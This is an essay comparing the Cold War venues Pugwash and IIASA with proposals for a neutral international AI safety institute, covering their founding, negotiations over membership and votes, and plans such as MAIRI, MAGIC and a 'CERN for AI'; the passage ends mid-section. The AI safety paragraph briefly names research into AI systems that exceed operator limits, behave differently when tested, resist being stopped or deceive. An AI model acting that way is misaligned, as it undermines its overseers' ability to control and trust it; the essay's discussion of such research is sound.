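# Cold War neutral venues for East–West science and proposals for a neutral AI safety research institute

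## Two Cold War venues and the question they raise for AI

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought together scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West during the Cold War. Pugwash began in July 1957 as a private meeting about nuclear weapons in a Nova Scotia village. IIASA was founded in October 1972 as a research institute and occupies a former Habsburg summer palace at Laxenburg, about 15 kilometres from Vienna. Both still operate. Several authors now propose a similar venue for artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers from rival states, above all the United States and China, would work together on how to make AI systems safe.

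Pugwash is a meeting series, with recurring conferences and no permanent research staff. Participants come for a few days of discussion and then return to their own laboratories. IIASA is a neutral institute, meaning a standing research body that employs scientists from both sides and is based in a state outside the rivalry. Its researchers moved to Austria on fixed-term contracts, some with their families. Two of them, the American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin, met there in 1981, although IIASA had hired them for different projects. They wrote at least thirteen papers together before they left, according to *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998). A four-day conference can introduce two such people, but they then go home to opposite sides of a closed border. An institute is also much harder to set up. It needs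 a building, a payroll and a lasting agreement among its members, whereas the first Pugwash meeting needed a guest list, a house and a wealthy host.

### How Pugwash began

The idea of a meeting came from physicists. After 1945, American and British atomic scientists campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. When that failed, they concluded that they had to talk to their Soviet colleagues, which was impossible while Stalin lived. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that preparations started soon after Stalin's death in March 1953. Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. By 1955 he and Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had an agenda ready but no conference at which to discuss it.

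The philosopher Bertrand Russell supplied the occasion. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and its crew of 23. Rotblat worked out from the radioactivity that the bomb's design produced far more fallout than American officials had admitted, and he told Russell. That December Russell spoke about the danger on the BBC. He then drafted a statement and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it shortly before he died on 18 April 1955. Russell read the text, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), to a packed press conference in London on 9 July.

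Its eleven signatories reasoned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, so neither side could now achieve military victory and both had to ask how to prevent the war. They called on scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils", and they undertook to avoid any word that would appeal to one bloc more than the other. Russell had wanted signatures from left and right, but only one signatory came from a communist country, Leopold Infeld of Poland, and none from the Soviet Union. Two signatories had footnotes added to qualify the text. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a declared Communist, wanted it stated that any limits on national sovereignty must be "agreed by all and in the interests of all", and the American geneticist Hermann Muller that arms reduction must be balanced.

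Russell first planned the conference for New Delhi in December 1956, but cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. He then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for a meeting at Eaton's house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* lists seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four Soviet scientists. Russell did not attend, but sent a recording.

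Rotblat and his colleagues thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, and they planned nothing beyond it. Rotblat credits its success to scientific habits of mind and to the fact that about 70 per cent of the participants were physicists who already knew each other's work. As a founder, he had reason to think well of scientists, but it is plausible that knowing each other's work gave the participants grounds for trust before they arrived. They also set modest aims. In their closing *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957, put online by Thinkers Lodge, Eaton's old house), they judged the fallout from tests so far to be a small hazard beside natural ones, and warned that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions. On diplomacy, they wrote that "even small agreements covering limited fields could be of great importance",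 since confidence between the powers would grow slowly, if at all.

The participants set up a committee of five to continue the work. Rotblat and Rabinowitch then polled American and British scientists about what sort of meeting they wanted. Few wanted large public gatherings that passed resolutions. Most preferred smaller meetings, either to clarify scientists' own thinking or to influence governments directly, and Pugwash came to do both. It has never had a written constitution. Its organisers invite people in a personal capacity and keep the press out of most sessions. That makes it an early case of what diplomats call track two, meaning unofficial talks between private people from rival states who often have ties to their governments. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

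### Why both governments wanted IIASA

IIASA began as an idea in the White House. According to *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė 2016), President Lyndon Johnson had talked of "building bridges" to Eastern Europe since May 1964. A memorandum of 8 July 1966 made this policy, committing the government to developing "areas of peaceful cooperation" with the Soviet Union and its allies. Johnson's officials proposed easing export controls (government limits on sending technology to other countries), guaranteeing credit for trade with Eastern Europe, and swapping cloud photographs from weather satellites. A joint East–West institute was a small item on the list. Secretary of State Dean Rusk delayed it because he feared it would lend recognition to East Germany, and Johnson left it out of his major bridge-building speech on 7 October. In December, Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national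 security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore the idea.

The doctrine of containment lay behind the policy. The diplomat George Kennan had predicted in 1947 that patient containment would lead to either the break-up or the "gradual mellowing of Soviet power". In McDonald's reading, the White House hoped that contact would speed the mellowing, or at least make a break-up safer. American officials kept this hope quiet. Bundy did not mention bridge-building in his written report on his first European tour, and neither did the National Academy of Sciences in its press release when the institute opened. In private, officials admitted to a *New York Times* reporter that they hoped the institute would help to liberalise the communist systems.

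They chose the subject of systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to study large problems such as energy supply, pollution or city services. The United States led the field, much of which had developed at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military. Johnson's aide Francis Bator argued that every advanced country, capitalist or communist, wanted to run its hospitals, subways and air traffic better. One possible reason Washington would help a rival do so, Rindzevičiūtė suggests, is that American officials did not think the methods were politically neutral. They thought the methods carried the assumptions of a market society, such as individual choice and negotiation, and expected Soviet managers who used them to absorb those assumptions.

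Soviet officials had their own reasons for wanting the institute. Soviet economists had been looking since the late 1950s for ways to revive central planning, and the state was taking on Siberian oil and gas fields, new transport systems and fast-growing cities. The chief Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, was deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin. In 1968 he told his Western counterparts that he was particularly keen on modern forecasting for use in planning. He later wrote openly that he had also hoped the institute would give Soviet scholars access to the best computers, which a Western embargo kept out of reach. In 1969 the Soviet government had given up designing its own computer system and decided to copy IBM's. The Soviets also had a diplomatic motive, since a seat for East Germany would raise that country's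 standing.

The Soviet side seems to have understood that the Americans hoped to change it from within, and went ahead because it expected to gain more than it risked. McDonald, who worked at IIASA and relied mostly on American documents, concludes from this that the two governments could agree because they wanted different things. Key people on both sides accepted that the United States had something to teach about systems methods and the Soviet Union something to learn. He also doubts that good research alone or better East–West relations alone would have led to IIASA, though he admits that the record supports the first doubt less often than the second.

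After six years of talks, delegates signed the charter in London on 3–4 October 1972. The twelve founding countries were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Austria provided the palace but was not a founding member. Each country joined through a National Member Organization, an academy or committee that formally holds the membership in place of the government.

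### AI safety research and the two rivals

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the dangers of AI systems. Some of it deals with misuse. A team might test whether a model will help an untrained person break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus, then look for ways to block that help. Other work deals with loss of human control. It examines whether a system that works unsupervised for hours stays within the limits its operators set, whether it behaves differently when it is being tested, and whether the operators can still stop it. Researchers often need frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because some dangers appear only above a certain level of ability.

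Many of AI's harms are local, as when a faulty program for sorting job applications hurts the people who applied, but others cross borders. An attacker can use a model in one country to write malicious software that spreads through another, and a virus grown with a model's help would spread like any other. Anyone can download, run and study the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its flaws reach every country where people use it, and the developer cannot recall it. Competition also links countries, though less visibly, because a developer that pauses to test its model loses ground if its foreign rivals carry on.

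The main rivals in late 2026 are the United States and China. American companies are pushing the frontier with the most advanced chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, and they keep most of their best models closed. Chinese companies, which American export controls cut off from those chips, are spreading cheaper open models around the world, including to American firms, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Safety rules that bound only one country would therefore leave the other's models in use almost everywhere, including in the country that made the rules.

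Each government distrusts the other's intentions. President Donald Trump has said that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for cooperating with China to slow AI development while keeping the chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The approach does have a Cold War precedent, since Johnson's policy also offered scientific exchange while an embargo on computers stayed in force. The embargo did not deter the Soviet government, but that government believed it had a good deal to learn. Chinese developers have made major advances without such an arrangement, and American officials already accuse them of extracting capabilities from American systems, so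 it would be hard to repeat the 1972 bargain, in which one side expected to learn from the other. There is still some interest on both sides. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the same month that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

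The Cold War venues are only partial precedents. Pugwash dealt with the most dangerous technology of its day, but its members discussed weapons and did not run laboratories together. IIASA's staff did work side by side for years, but its founders had excluded strategic topics from the programme at the start. A neutral AI safety institute would have to combine the two by conducting joint research on a technology in which both governments are seeking a decisive advantage, something neither Cold War venue attempted.

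### What counts as having worked

People who call Pugwash or IIASA a success can mean that the venue came to exist, that it lasted, that it produced sound research, or that it affected policy. A venue can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

Existence was an achievement in itself. As late as 1969 Gvishiani and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences both doubted that the institute would ever open. As for lasting, IIASA got through seventeen years of the Cold War, and through seven years in the 1980s without White House support. Pugwash has national groups in over 30 countries today, by the count in British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*

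The evidence on IIASA's research is good but mixed. McDonald lists strong successes, controversial successes and "a fair share of disappointments", and notes that every outside review ended in further support. Pugwash can hardly be judged on research, since its study groups prepared analysis to pass quietly to governments.

The two venues differ most in their influence on policy. McDonald found little evidence that what individuals learned about the other side at IIASA systematically informed any member country's policy. IIASA says that its 1980s study of water pollution still underlies water policy design in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union. Both can be true, since McDonald's finding concerns personal understanding and IIASA's claim concerns published research, but IIASA is describing its own work. Pugwash has a stronger claim to policy influence. It shared the 1995 Nobel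 Peace Prize with Rotblat, and several historians credit it with a part in arms control treaties. Kraft and Sachse caution that the basic account of Pugwash came from participants and biographers, and that historians still know little about how the organisation worked internally.

The American hope of mellowing Soviet rule would make a poor fifth test, because nobody can separate the effect of one small institute from everything else that changed the Soviet Union. But that hope explains why Johnson's officials could have been content with the first two tests. They wanted contact, and a venue that opened and stayed open provided it. Contact alone would not be enough for an AI safety institute. It could employ Chinese and American researchers for twenty years without making any model safer, if developers and governments never used its findings.

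## What the proposals for a neutral AI institute ask for

*International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review, covered forty-nine plans for new international AI bodies, from scientific panels to inspectorates. The smaller group of writers who want a research institute disagree about what it should do. Some want it to study how to make AI safe. Others want countries to build frontier models together, or want a body that can enforce common limits on everyone. The label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is used for several of these ideas, so an endorsement of one can easily be mistaken for an endorsement of another.

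In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight jobs that an international body might do and divided them into two groups, one for research and the spread of technology and the other for rulemaking and enforcement. Within the research group, they separated safety research from the development of frontier AI and assigned the two to different institutions.

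Each aim would require different things from the member states. Safety researchers can study models that others have built and publish what they find. A joint developer would own some of the most valuable and dangerous AI systems, so its members would have to agree on who may use them. An enforcement body needs the right to inspect and some way to punish violations, but it could operate without a research laboratory.

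### Plans for a research institute

The proposal most similar to IIASA dates from June 2019. In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, Fischer and Wenger (2019) argued that AI resources were concentrating in a few large companies, particularly American and Chinese ones. Governments had also begun to treat AI as a strategic asset, which worked against open research. Fischer and Wenger proposed that Switzerland host a neutral, international hub for basic AI research. It would have four functions: attracting the best AI researchers, studying and helping to manage the technical and social risks of AI, contributing to norms and good practice, and training researchers. Its staff might also develop AI applications for particular global problems.

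Safety is only part of the hub's proposed programme. Fischer and Wenger's short proposal included no budget and no terms on which the hub would obtain models or computing power. They noted that public research institutions were already falling behind the big companies, and the hub would have started at the same disadvantage unless it had its own solution.

Stanford University's plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) is much more detailed, and it is not neutral. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, recommended such an institute in March 2021, and *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) set out how it could work. The plan would place MAIRI at an American university, with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, as its main sponsor.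 Foreign members would contribute money, hardware, data or staff on a sliding scale. MAIRI would run its own laboratory for basic and applied AI research and AI governance, and could rent commercial computing power until it could afford to build its own. Member governments would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would agree on specific projects.

The members would be "like-minded" states. Zhang and colleagues noted nine countries with which the United States already had suitable ties: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Britain. They wanted MAIRI to reinforce American leadership in AI and to show that technology built on democratic values could be as powerful and profitable as technology that undermines them, so China's absence follows from the institute's purpose. They feared that consulting too many governments at the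 start, even like-minded ones, would slow the negotiations. They had some reason to worry, since the talks that led to IIASA took six years.

Ho and colleagues called their proposed research institute the AI Safety Project and modelled its scale on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The project would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers and access to leading developers' models under negotiated agreements. It would recruit experts to work out how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body, because companies and non-profit groups hold much of the expertise. The project would publish findings relevant to safety, and its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

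Ho and colleagues were less definite about who should belong. Because perceptions of AI risk differ around the world, they expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to take the lead. They wanted broad membership in the long run, so that developers everywhere would recognise and use the research. But they also suggested restricting membership to stop participants from copying the models they study. These two aims would most obviously conflict over whether to admit China.

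Only one of these plans explicitly borrows from IIASA. Anthony De Luca-Baratta, an intern at the think tank that publishes The National Interest, proposed it in the magazine's article *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* The United States and China would jointly fund an International AI Safety Institute and staff it with leading researchers from around the world, though he did not name a host. If that proved too ambitious, each country could fund safety research at home and the two could hold an annual conference, an arrangement closer to Pugwash.

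De Luca-Baratta argued that the plan needs little trust. IIASA did only non-secret research, he wrote, so spying and theft never became major problems there. Most research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) likewise appears in open journals, so the two countries could share it while still competing to develop AI. This works for research that scientists can do with published methods and open-weight models, but it does not cover tests of closed frontier models or of a model's ability to help make weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that testing models for weapons-related abilities could leak sensitive national security information to the other side.

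### Plans to build frontier models together

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. Its Large Hadron Collider cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build. CERN is therefore a precedent for sharing the cost of expensive equipment, whereas IIASA's founders wanted to bring rivals into the same building. The two purposes can overlap, but most plans that invoke CERN are about scale.

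Miles Brundage, a co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, later proposed a far larger scheme than their AI Safety Project. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a coalition of companies and countries, small at first, that would begin by designing secure chips and data centres. Its members would then work together on safety research and agree on a plan for building AI well beyond human intelligence. After carrying out that plan, they would distribute versions of the resulting AI around the world. Brundage's main practical argument is that several competing companies are now nearly level, so each has little room to slow down when a safety problem appears, whereas a single project with a long lead could take its time. He acknowledges that the idea still lacks a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and governments.

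The European version has a different motive, as it is concerned with Europe's position in the technology industry as well as with safety. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants the European Union (EU) to create a new institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its report *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years and proposes a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU uses for large research partnerships. The think tank's companion report, by Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, would admit like-minded countries from outside the EU.

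Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went furthest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that could do most human work. Under an international treaty, MAGIC would become the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud-computing companies would block larger jobs, and governments would check on one another. MAGIC would start from the largest models of the time and look for safer designs of equal ability. If it could not show that the new designs were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

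MAGIC would also need a neutral and secure location, and the proposal gives Singapore as an example. It would be much less open than IIASA. Staff would work in separate compartments, on machines with no internet connection, and would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who broke a secrecy agreement could go to prison. Reviewers would vet research before MAGIC shared it, even with scientists from member countries. The proposal includes this rule because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller, more predictable model could also let others make the largest models much stronger.

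MAGIC combines safety research, joint development and enforcement in one design, though governments would do most of the enforcing. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, published a design that divides the work between a "CERN for AI", which would train frontier models in one facility, and a separate agency, which would monitor computing. Under this design, only countries that accepted verifiable rules could import large numbers of chips.

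### Who would belong

The table sets the main plans side by side.

| Plan | Host | Members | Funding | Research subject | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Wenger's hub | Switzerland | International, no list | Not specified | Basic AI research, including risks | Not specified | Favours openness, no detailed rules |
| MAIRI, by Zhang and colleagues | An American university | The United States and like-minded states | Member governments, on a sliding scale | Basic and applied AI, governance | Own laboratory, rented computing at first | Open data, with security screening of staff |
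| AI Safety Project, by Ho and colleagues | None named | American and British leadership at first, broad later | Pooled contributions | Technical AI safety | Agreements with developers | Safety findings public, other inventions licensed |
| De Luca-Baratta's institute, in The National Interest | None named | The United States and China | Both governments | Alignment | Not specified | Non-secret research |
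| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | A neutral state, such as Singapore | All states that sign the treaty | Member states | Safe designs, then more capable AI | Trains its own and bars others from doing so | Secret until vetted |
| Brundage's coalition | None named, possibly several sites | Companies and countries, few at first | Pooled by companies and governments | Security, safety, then superhuman AI | Builds its own | Open about its conduct, guarded about methods |
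| European "CERN for AI", by the Centre for Future Generations | The EU | The EU and like-minded countries | €30–35 billion over three years | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Builds its own | Openness within security limits |

Only De Luca-Baratta's institute and MAGIC give China a leading role. De Luca-Baratta would make China one of two funders, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the United States and China could champion the treaty. Fischer and Wenger did not discuss China's place in their hub, but it could presumably join, since they wanted voices from every region of the world. Ho and colleagues would leave broad membership until later. Brundage lists how many countries would join, and which ones, among the details that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open. MAIRI and the European plan are for allies, although both use the vocabulary of international science.

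The two plans with a neutral host in the table date from 2019 and 2023, and more recent work has mostly taken other directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes global enforcement modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI partnership of companies and governments that the United States would lead for its allies. Rivals would share the rules but would not build AI together. Governments have also set up national AI safety institutes and linked some of them in a network. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warned that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested associate or observer places for individual Chinese scientists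 and university centres.

### Which aim fits the IIASA precedent

IIASA offers a real precedent for only one of the three aims, safety research. Its members paid for studies of shared problems and let their scientists work on them together. No member had to give up a technology or open its facilities to inspectors, and either superpower could have left without losing anything it needed for its defence. A joint frontier developer would require the United States and China to pool the technology they are competing over. The usual precedent for enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and sets safety standards.

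Neutral ground would also serve a different purpose for MAGIC than it did for IIASA. At Laxenburg, it let scientists meet without either side having to travel to the other's capital. A neutral site for MAGIC would have to reassure both powers that neither could seize the most powerful AI in the world. That is a lot to ask of a small host state, and IIASA's history doesn't show whether one could do it, because IIASA never held anything worth seizing.

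Ho and colleagues rated each function against several goals. They judged that safety research might help make AI development safe but would not reduce the geopolitical risks of AI, such as pressure on governments to regulate lightly for fear of falling behind. They looked to monitoring and control of inputs such as chips to reduce those risks. This need not contradict the hopes of Johnson's officials for IIASA, because Ho and colleagues rated the research, not the contact between researchers.

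*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a research institute would be of little use because the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will. It says that the realistic version of a CERN for AI, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leaders, would do little for safety. A version that merged the leading companies and paused everyone else would do a great deal, it argues, but the companies would never agree to it. The essay proposes starting with a treaty that sets "red lines", then creating an inspectorate like the IAEA, and working out the technical details afterwards. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals developed in roughly that order.

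The argument is strong against plans that offer research in place of rules, but weaker against plans that use research to prepare for rules, because inspectors need tests that both sides accept. Pugwash also doesn't fit the proposed order well, since its scientists began meeting years before governments signed the main nuclear arms control treaties. The author concedes that readers who reject the premise about enforcement may reach a different conclusion, and the argument does depend mostly on that premise. A treaty that forbids dangerous models will be hard to apply if nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

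### Would an institute draw researchers away from the labs?

Even people who want more safety research have a general objection to putting it in a separate institute. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and many work for the companies that build frontier models, where they can see how a system is trained, learn its quirks before the public does, and argue against a risky release. A researcher who moves to a neutral country gives most of that up. Ho and colleagues raised this as a main difficulty for their own AI Safety Project, writing that safety research may be best done close to development and that the companies need enough safety expertise in-house. Four of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, so they were well placed to judge this but perhaps also had an interest in keeping the research at the companies.

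Elliot Jones, in an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, added that researchers who left would be less able to monitor risks on the ground. He also doubted that the best people would come, because an institute devoted to safety would probably not control the most capable systems, and some researchers would not want to work behind the frontier. The institute would also have to compete with private companies to attract and keep staff.

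Ho and colleagues proposed dual appointments as a remedy, so that a safety researcher could keep a post at a company and hold a second or advisory post at the institute. They also thought the problem might shrink if AI safety became a profession separate from research and development. The institute might also increase the supply of safety researchers, because its standing, computing power and engineers could attract people from other work. Jones reported that supporters of a CERN for AI similarly hoped a public institute would give academics and students an alternative to joining a big technology company.

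Brundage, by contrast, thinks the present arrangement already wastes talent, because the best safety engineer helps only one company, and possibly not the one with the most advanced system. If he is right, the same people could do more good at an institute whose results reach every developer than scattered among competitors. That depends on whether safety methods developed for one company's models also work on another's. Central development would make sense for a general method of detecting deception in models, but not for a fix to a fault in one company's training process.

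Dual appointments would probably work better in an allied institute than in one that includes China. An American company might lend a researcher to colleagues in London for two days a week, but both the company and the American government would be much warier of a shared office with staff from a Chinese competitor. Fixed-term contracts like IIASA's are another way to limit the loss. However, a two-year absence matters more in AI, where a researcher could return to find that the company had replaced its models several times.

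The objection is therefore strongest for work that depends on seeing a frontier model in development, and much weaker for research that scientists can do from outside the companies. Ho and colleagues noted that studies of a model's internal workings may not need the latest system, and that a team can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through an ordinary remote connection. An institute could also recruit first from universities, so the companies would lose little. It would then begin with fewer people who know how the companies work, so negotiating access to closed models would be even more important.

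### What exists and what remains on paper

No government has built a neutral institute of the kind that Fischer and Wenger, De Luca-Baratta, or Hausenloy and colleagues described. The AI Safety Project and Brundage's coalition also remain proposals. The commission's recommendation gave MAIRI official backing, but Ho and colleagues still placed it in an exploratory phase in July 2023, and it appears not to have gone much further.

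The EU has funded a different kind of body, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it launched at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*, 2025). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* had described the planned body as a "CERN for AI". RAISE is a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and money for scientists who use AI in fields such as medicine and disaster prediction. Its pilot has €107 million (ERA Portal Austria, 2025), roughly a third of one per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for. RAISE was still in the pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for members of its academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

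Some European scientists consider this a misuse of CERN's name. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece on a research policy news site, called for a single large research centre and argued that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of one. The Commission has since pursued joint model-building separately, opening a competition in February 2026 to fund one project that will train a frontier model in Europe (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The competition's stated purpose is European sovereignty in AI, so it has even less to do with a neutral venue than RAISE does.

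Singapore has come closer to the idea, with more modest arrangements. FAR.AI, an independent non-profit that researches AI safety, has opened a permanent office there, its first outside its home country (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*). The office puts safety researchers in a country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, but it belongs to one private organisation and has no member states. Singapore also hosts the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Scientists from different regions attended the 2026 exchange to identify research priorities. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), argues that even competitors gain from sharing certain safety research. The exchange is a meeting that produces a written document, much like Pugwash in 1957.

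The United States and China already both belong to one standing research institute, IIASA, although AI safety is not its main focus. IIASA reported in January 2025 that both were members and that China had been one since 2002.

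## Membership, votes and money

IIASA's founders decided in 1968 to make academies and committees its members, rather than governments, to get around a dispute over East Germany. They then spent almost four more years settling who would run the institute, how its members would vote and what each would pay. An AI institute would have to settle the same matters and would face its own dispute over Taiwan.

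### East Germany and the Sussex meeting

In the mid-1960s neither the United States nor West Germany recognised East Germany as a state. West Germany opposed full and equal East German participation in international bodies, while the Soviet Union was looking for ways to raise its ally's standing. This dispute would hardly have affected an institute with only two members, but McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's envoy, and Jermen Gvishiani, the chief Soviet negotiator, agreed early on that the institute would be more stable with several. Gvishiani then pushed for East Germany to be one of them. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard specialist in decision-making who worked on the negotiations almost from the start and became IIASA's first director, called this "our first crisis". He described the talks in a lecture at IIASA in 1992.

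Both negotiators at first tried to put off the question of East German membership. In August 1967 Bundy asked the White House whether he should tell the Soviets that the two Germanies could not have equal treatment, and officials preferred not to raise the subject. Gvishiani told the American ambassador in January 1968 that he too would rather avoid the problem than press for membership.

This worked until the organizers had to decide whom to invite. In February 1968 Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister, invited the United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and Italy to send up to four experts each to the University of Sussex that June. The experts would speak for themselves and not commit their governments. Zuckerman did not invite East Germany, and Gvishiani warned that he might not come without an "acceptable solution". According to McDonald,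 Zuckerman then hinted that Gvishiani could put an East German on the Soviet team, an idea he had already cleared with the West German foreign ministry. That would still have left East Germany without a team of its own, while West Germany had one. Just before the meeting Moscow withdrew by cable, along with Poland and East Germany, and blamed new tension over Berlin. In October Gvishiani explained more fully that once people knew a West German team was coming, the question of East German participation had become more important than it needed to be.

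The Sussex meeting went ahead with five Western countries. Raiffa remembered that the participants discussed founding the institute without the Soviets, decided that nobody would take such an institute seriously, and went home thinking the project was dead. The mood seems less gloomy in the letters that McDonald read. The participants set up a planning group under Zuckerman, and by 12 July Gvishiani had written to Bundy to stress that the Soviets were still interested. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August had no visible effect on the talks.

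On 8 December 1968 Zuckerman, Bundy, Gvishiani and the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei met in Vienna and agreed in writing that the institute would be non-governmental, scientific in spirit and open to others. Its members would be scientific bodies, so no Western government would have to sign a document alongside East Germany's. At the 1971 planning meeting, the Max Planck Society represented West Germany and the academy of sciences in East Berlin represented East Germany.

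Raiffa admitted that nobody was quite sure what "nongovernmental" meant, since governments were going to pay. The American money passed from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body. At a London meeting in December 1970, the negotiators likewise described their talks as "completely informal and unofficial", but each then confirmed for the record that he had authority to negotiate for his government.

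The pretence was still useful. It kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the matter, which gave Gvishiani more freedom, and it let negotiators try out ideas without binding anyone. But the negotiators also had to maintain it. France could exempt the institute from tax only under an intergovernmental agreement, which Washington and Bonn refused to sign, and this was one reason the institute went to Austria.

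Academy membership could solve the problem only if West Germany accepted East Germans in the room. Willy Brandt, who became chancellor in October 1969, was willing to. The two German states recognised each other on 21 December 1972, eleven weeks after the founders signed IIASA's charter, and Brandt later said that he would have supported East German membership even in an intergovernmental institute. McDonald points out that nobody could have counted on this during the talks. Academy membership therefore gave the founders time while West German policy changed, but it might have helped very little if Bonn had kept its old position.

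### A Soviet chairman and an American director

The two sides met in Moscow in the summer of 1969 and agreed on how to divide the institute's top posts. Bundy, Zuckerman and Peccei had come to see Gvishiani, and according to Raiffa the formal sessions achieved little until a few of them went for a walk in the woods. They came back with an agreement that the institute would work in English, as Gvishiani had suggested, and would be in Britain, with an American as director and a Soviet as chair of the governing Council. Zuckerman's written record of the meeting left out the deal on the posts and the site.

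After Richard Nixon became president, Bundy and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed that a Republican administration could not comfortably be represented by a well-known Democrat. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, took over as negotiator. His legal adviser, Charles Maechling, told McDonald that nobody had informed Handler of the unwritten Moscow deal and that Handler would not have felt bound by it, but Handler's team expected the same division of posts anyway.

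Each side then argued for more power for the post it would hold. The Soviets wanted a strong Council, with one representative from each member, and the Americans wanted a director with freedom to act. The Soviets also asked for a Soviet deputy director to balance the American director. In 1972, Gvishiani conceded the last point in dispute, the director's right to appoint research leaders. McDonald thinks he did so partly because he had come to trust Raiffa, the Americans' choice for director.

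Zuckerman formally chaired the planning, but Gvishiani wanted the two superpowers to keep control of it, and there was some friction between the two men. There were also long disputes over wording. The working title in 1968 had been the International Center for the Study of Problems Common to Advanced Industrialized Societies, and the Soviets, who had missed the meeting where it was chosen, objected to almost every part. Raiffa suggested "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant and the institute would start with a clean slate. The State Department threatened to hold up funding if the phrase "advanced societies" disappeared from the charter. The compromise, "modern societies", took six months to reach. French foreign ministry officials, whom Zuckerman had asked to check the text, then queried that phrase, and it took another three months to satisfy them.

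### The mutual veto in numbers

Neither bloc would join an institute where the other could outvote it. In 1970 the negotiators agreed that decisions would need four-fifths of the votes. The eight countries then expected to join were the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy in the West, and the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany in the East. Four-fifths of eight is 6.4, so a decision would have needed seven votes. The five Western members would have had to win over two of the three Eastern ones.

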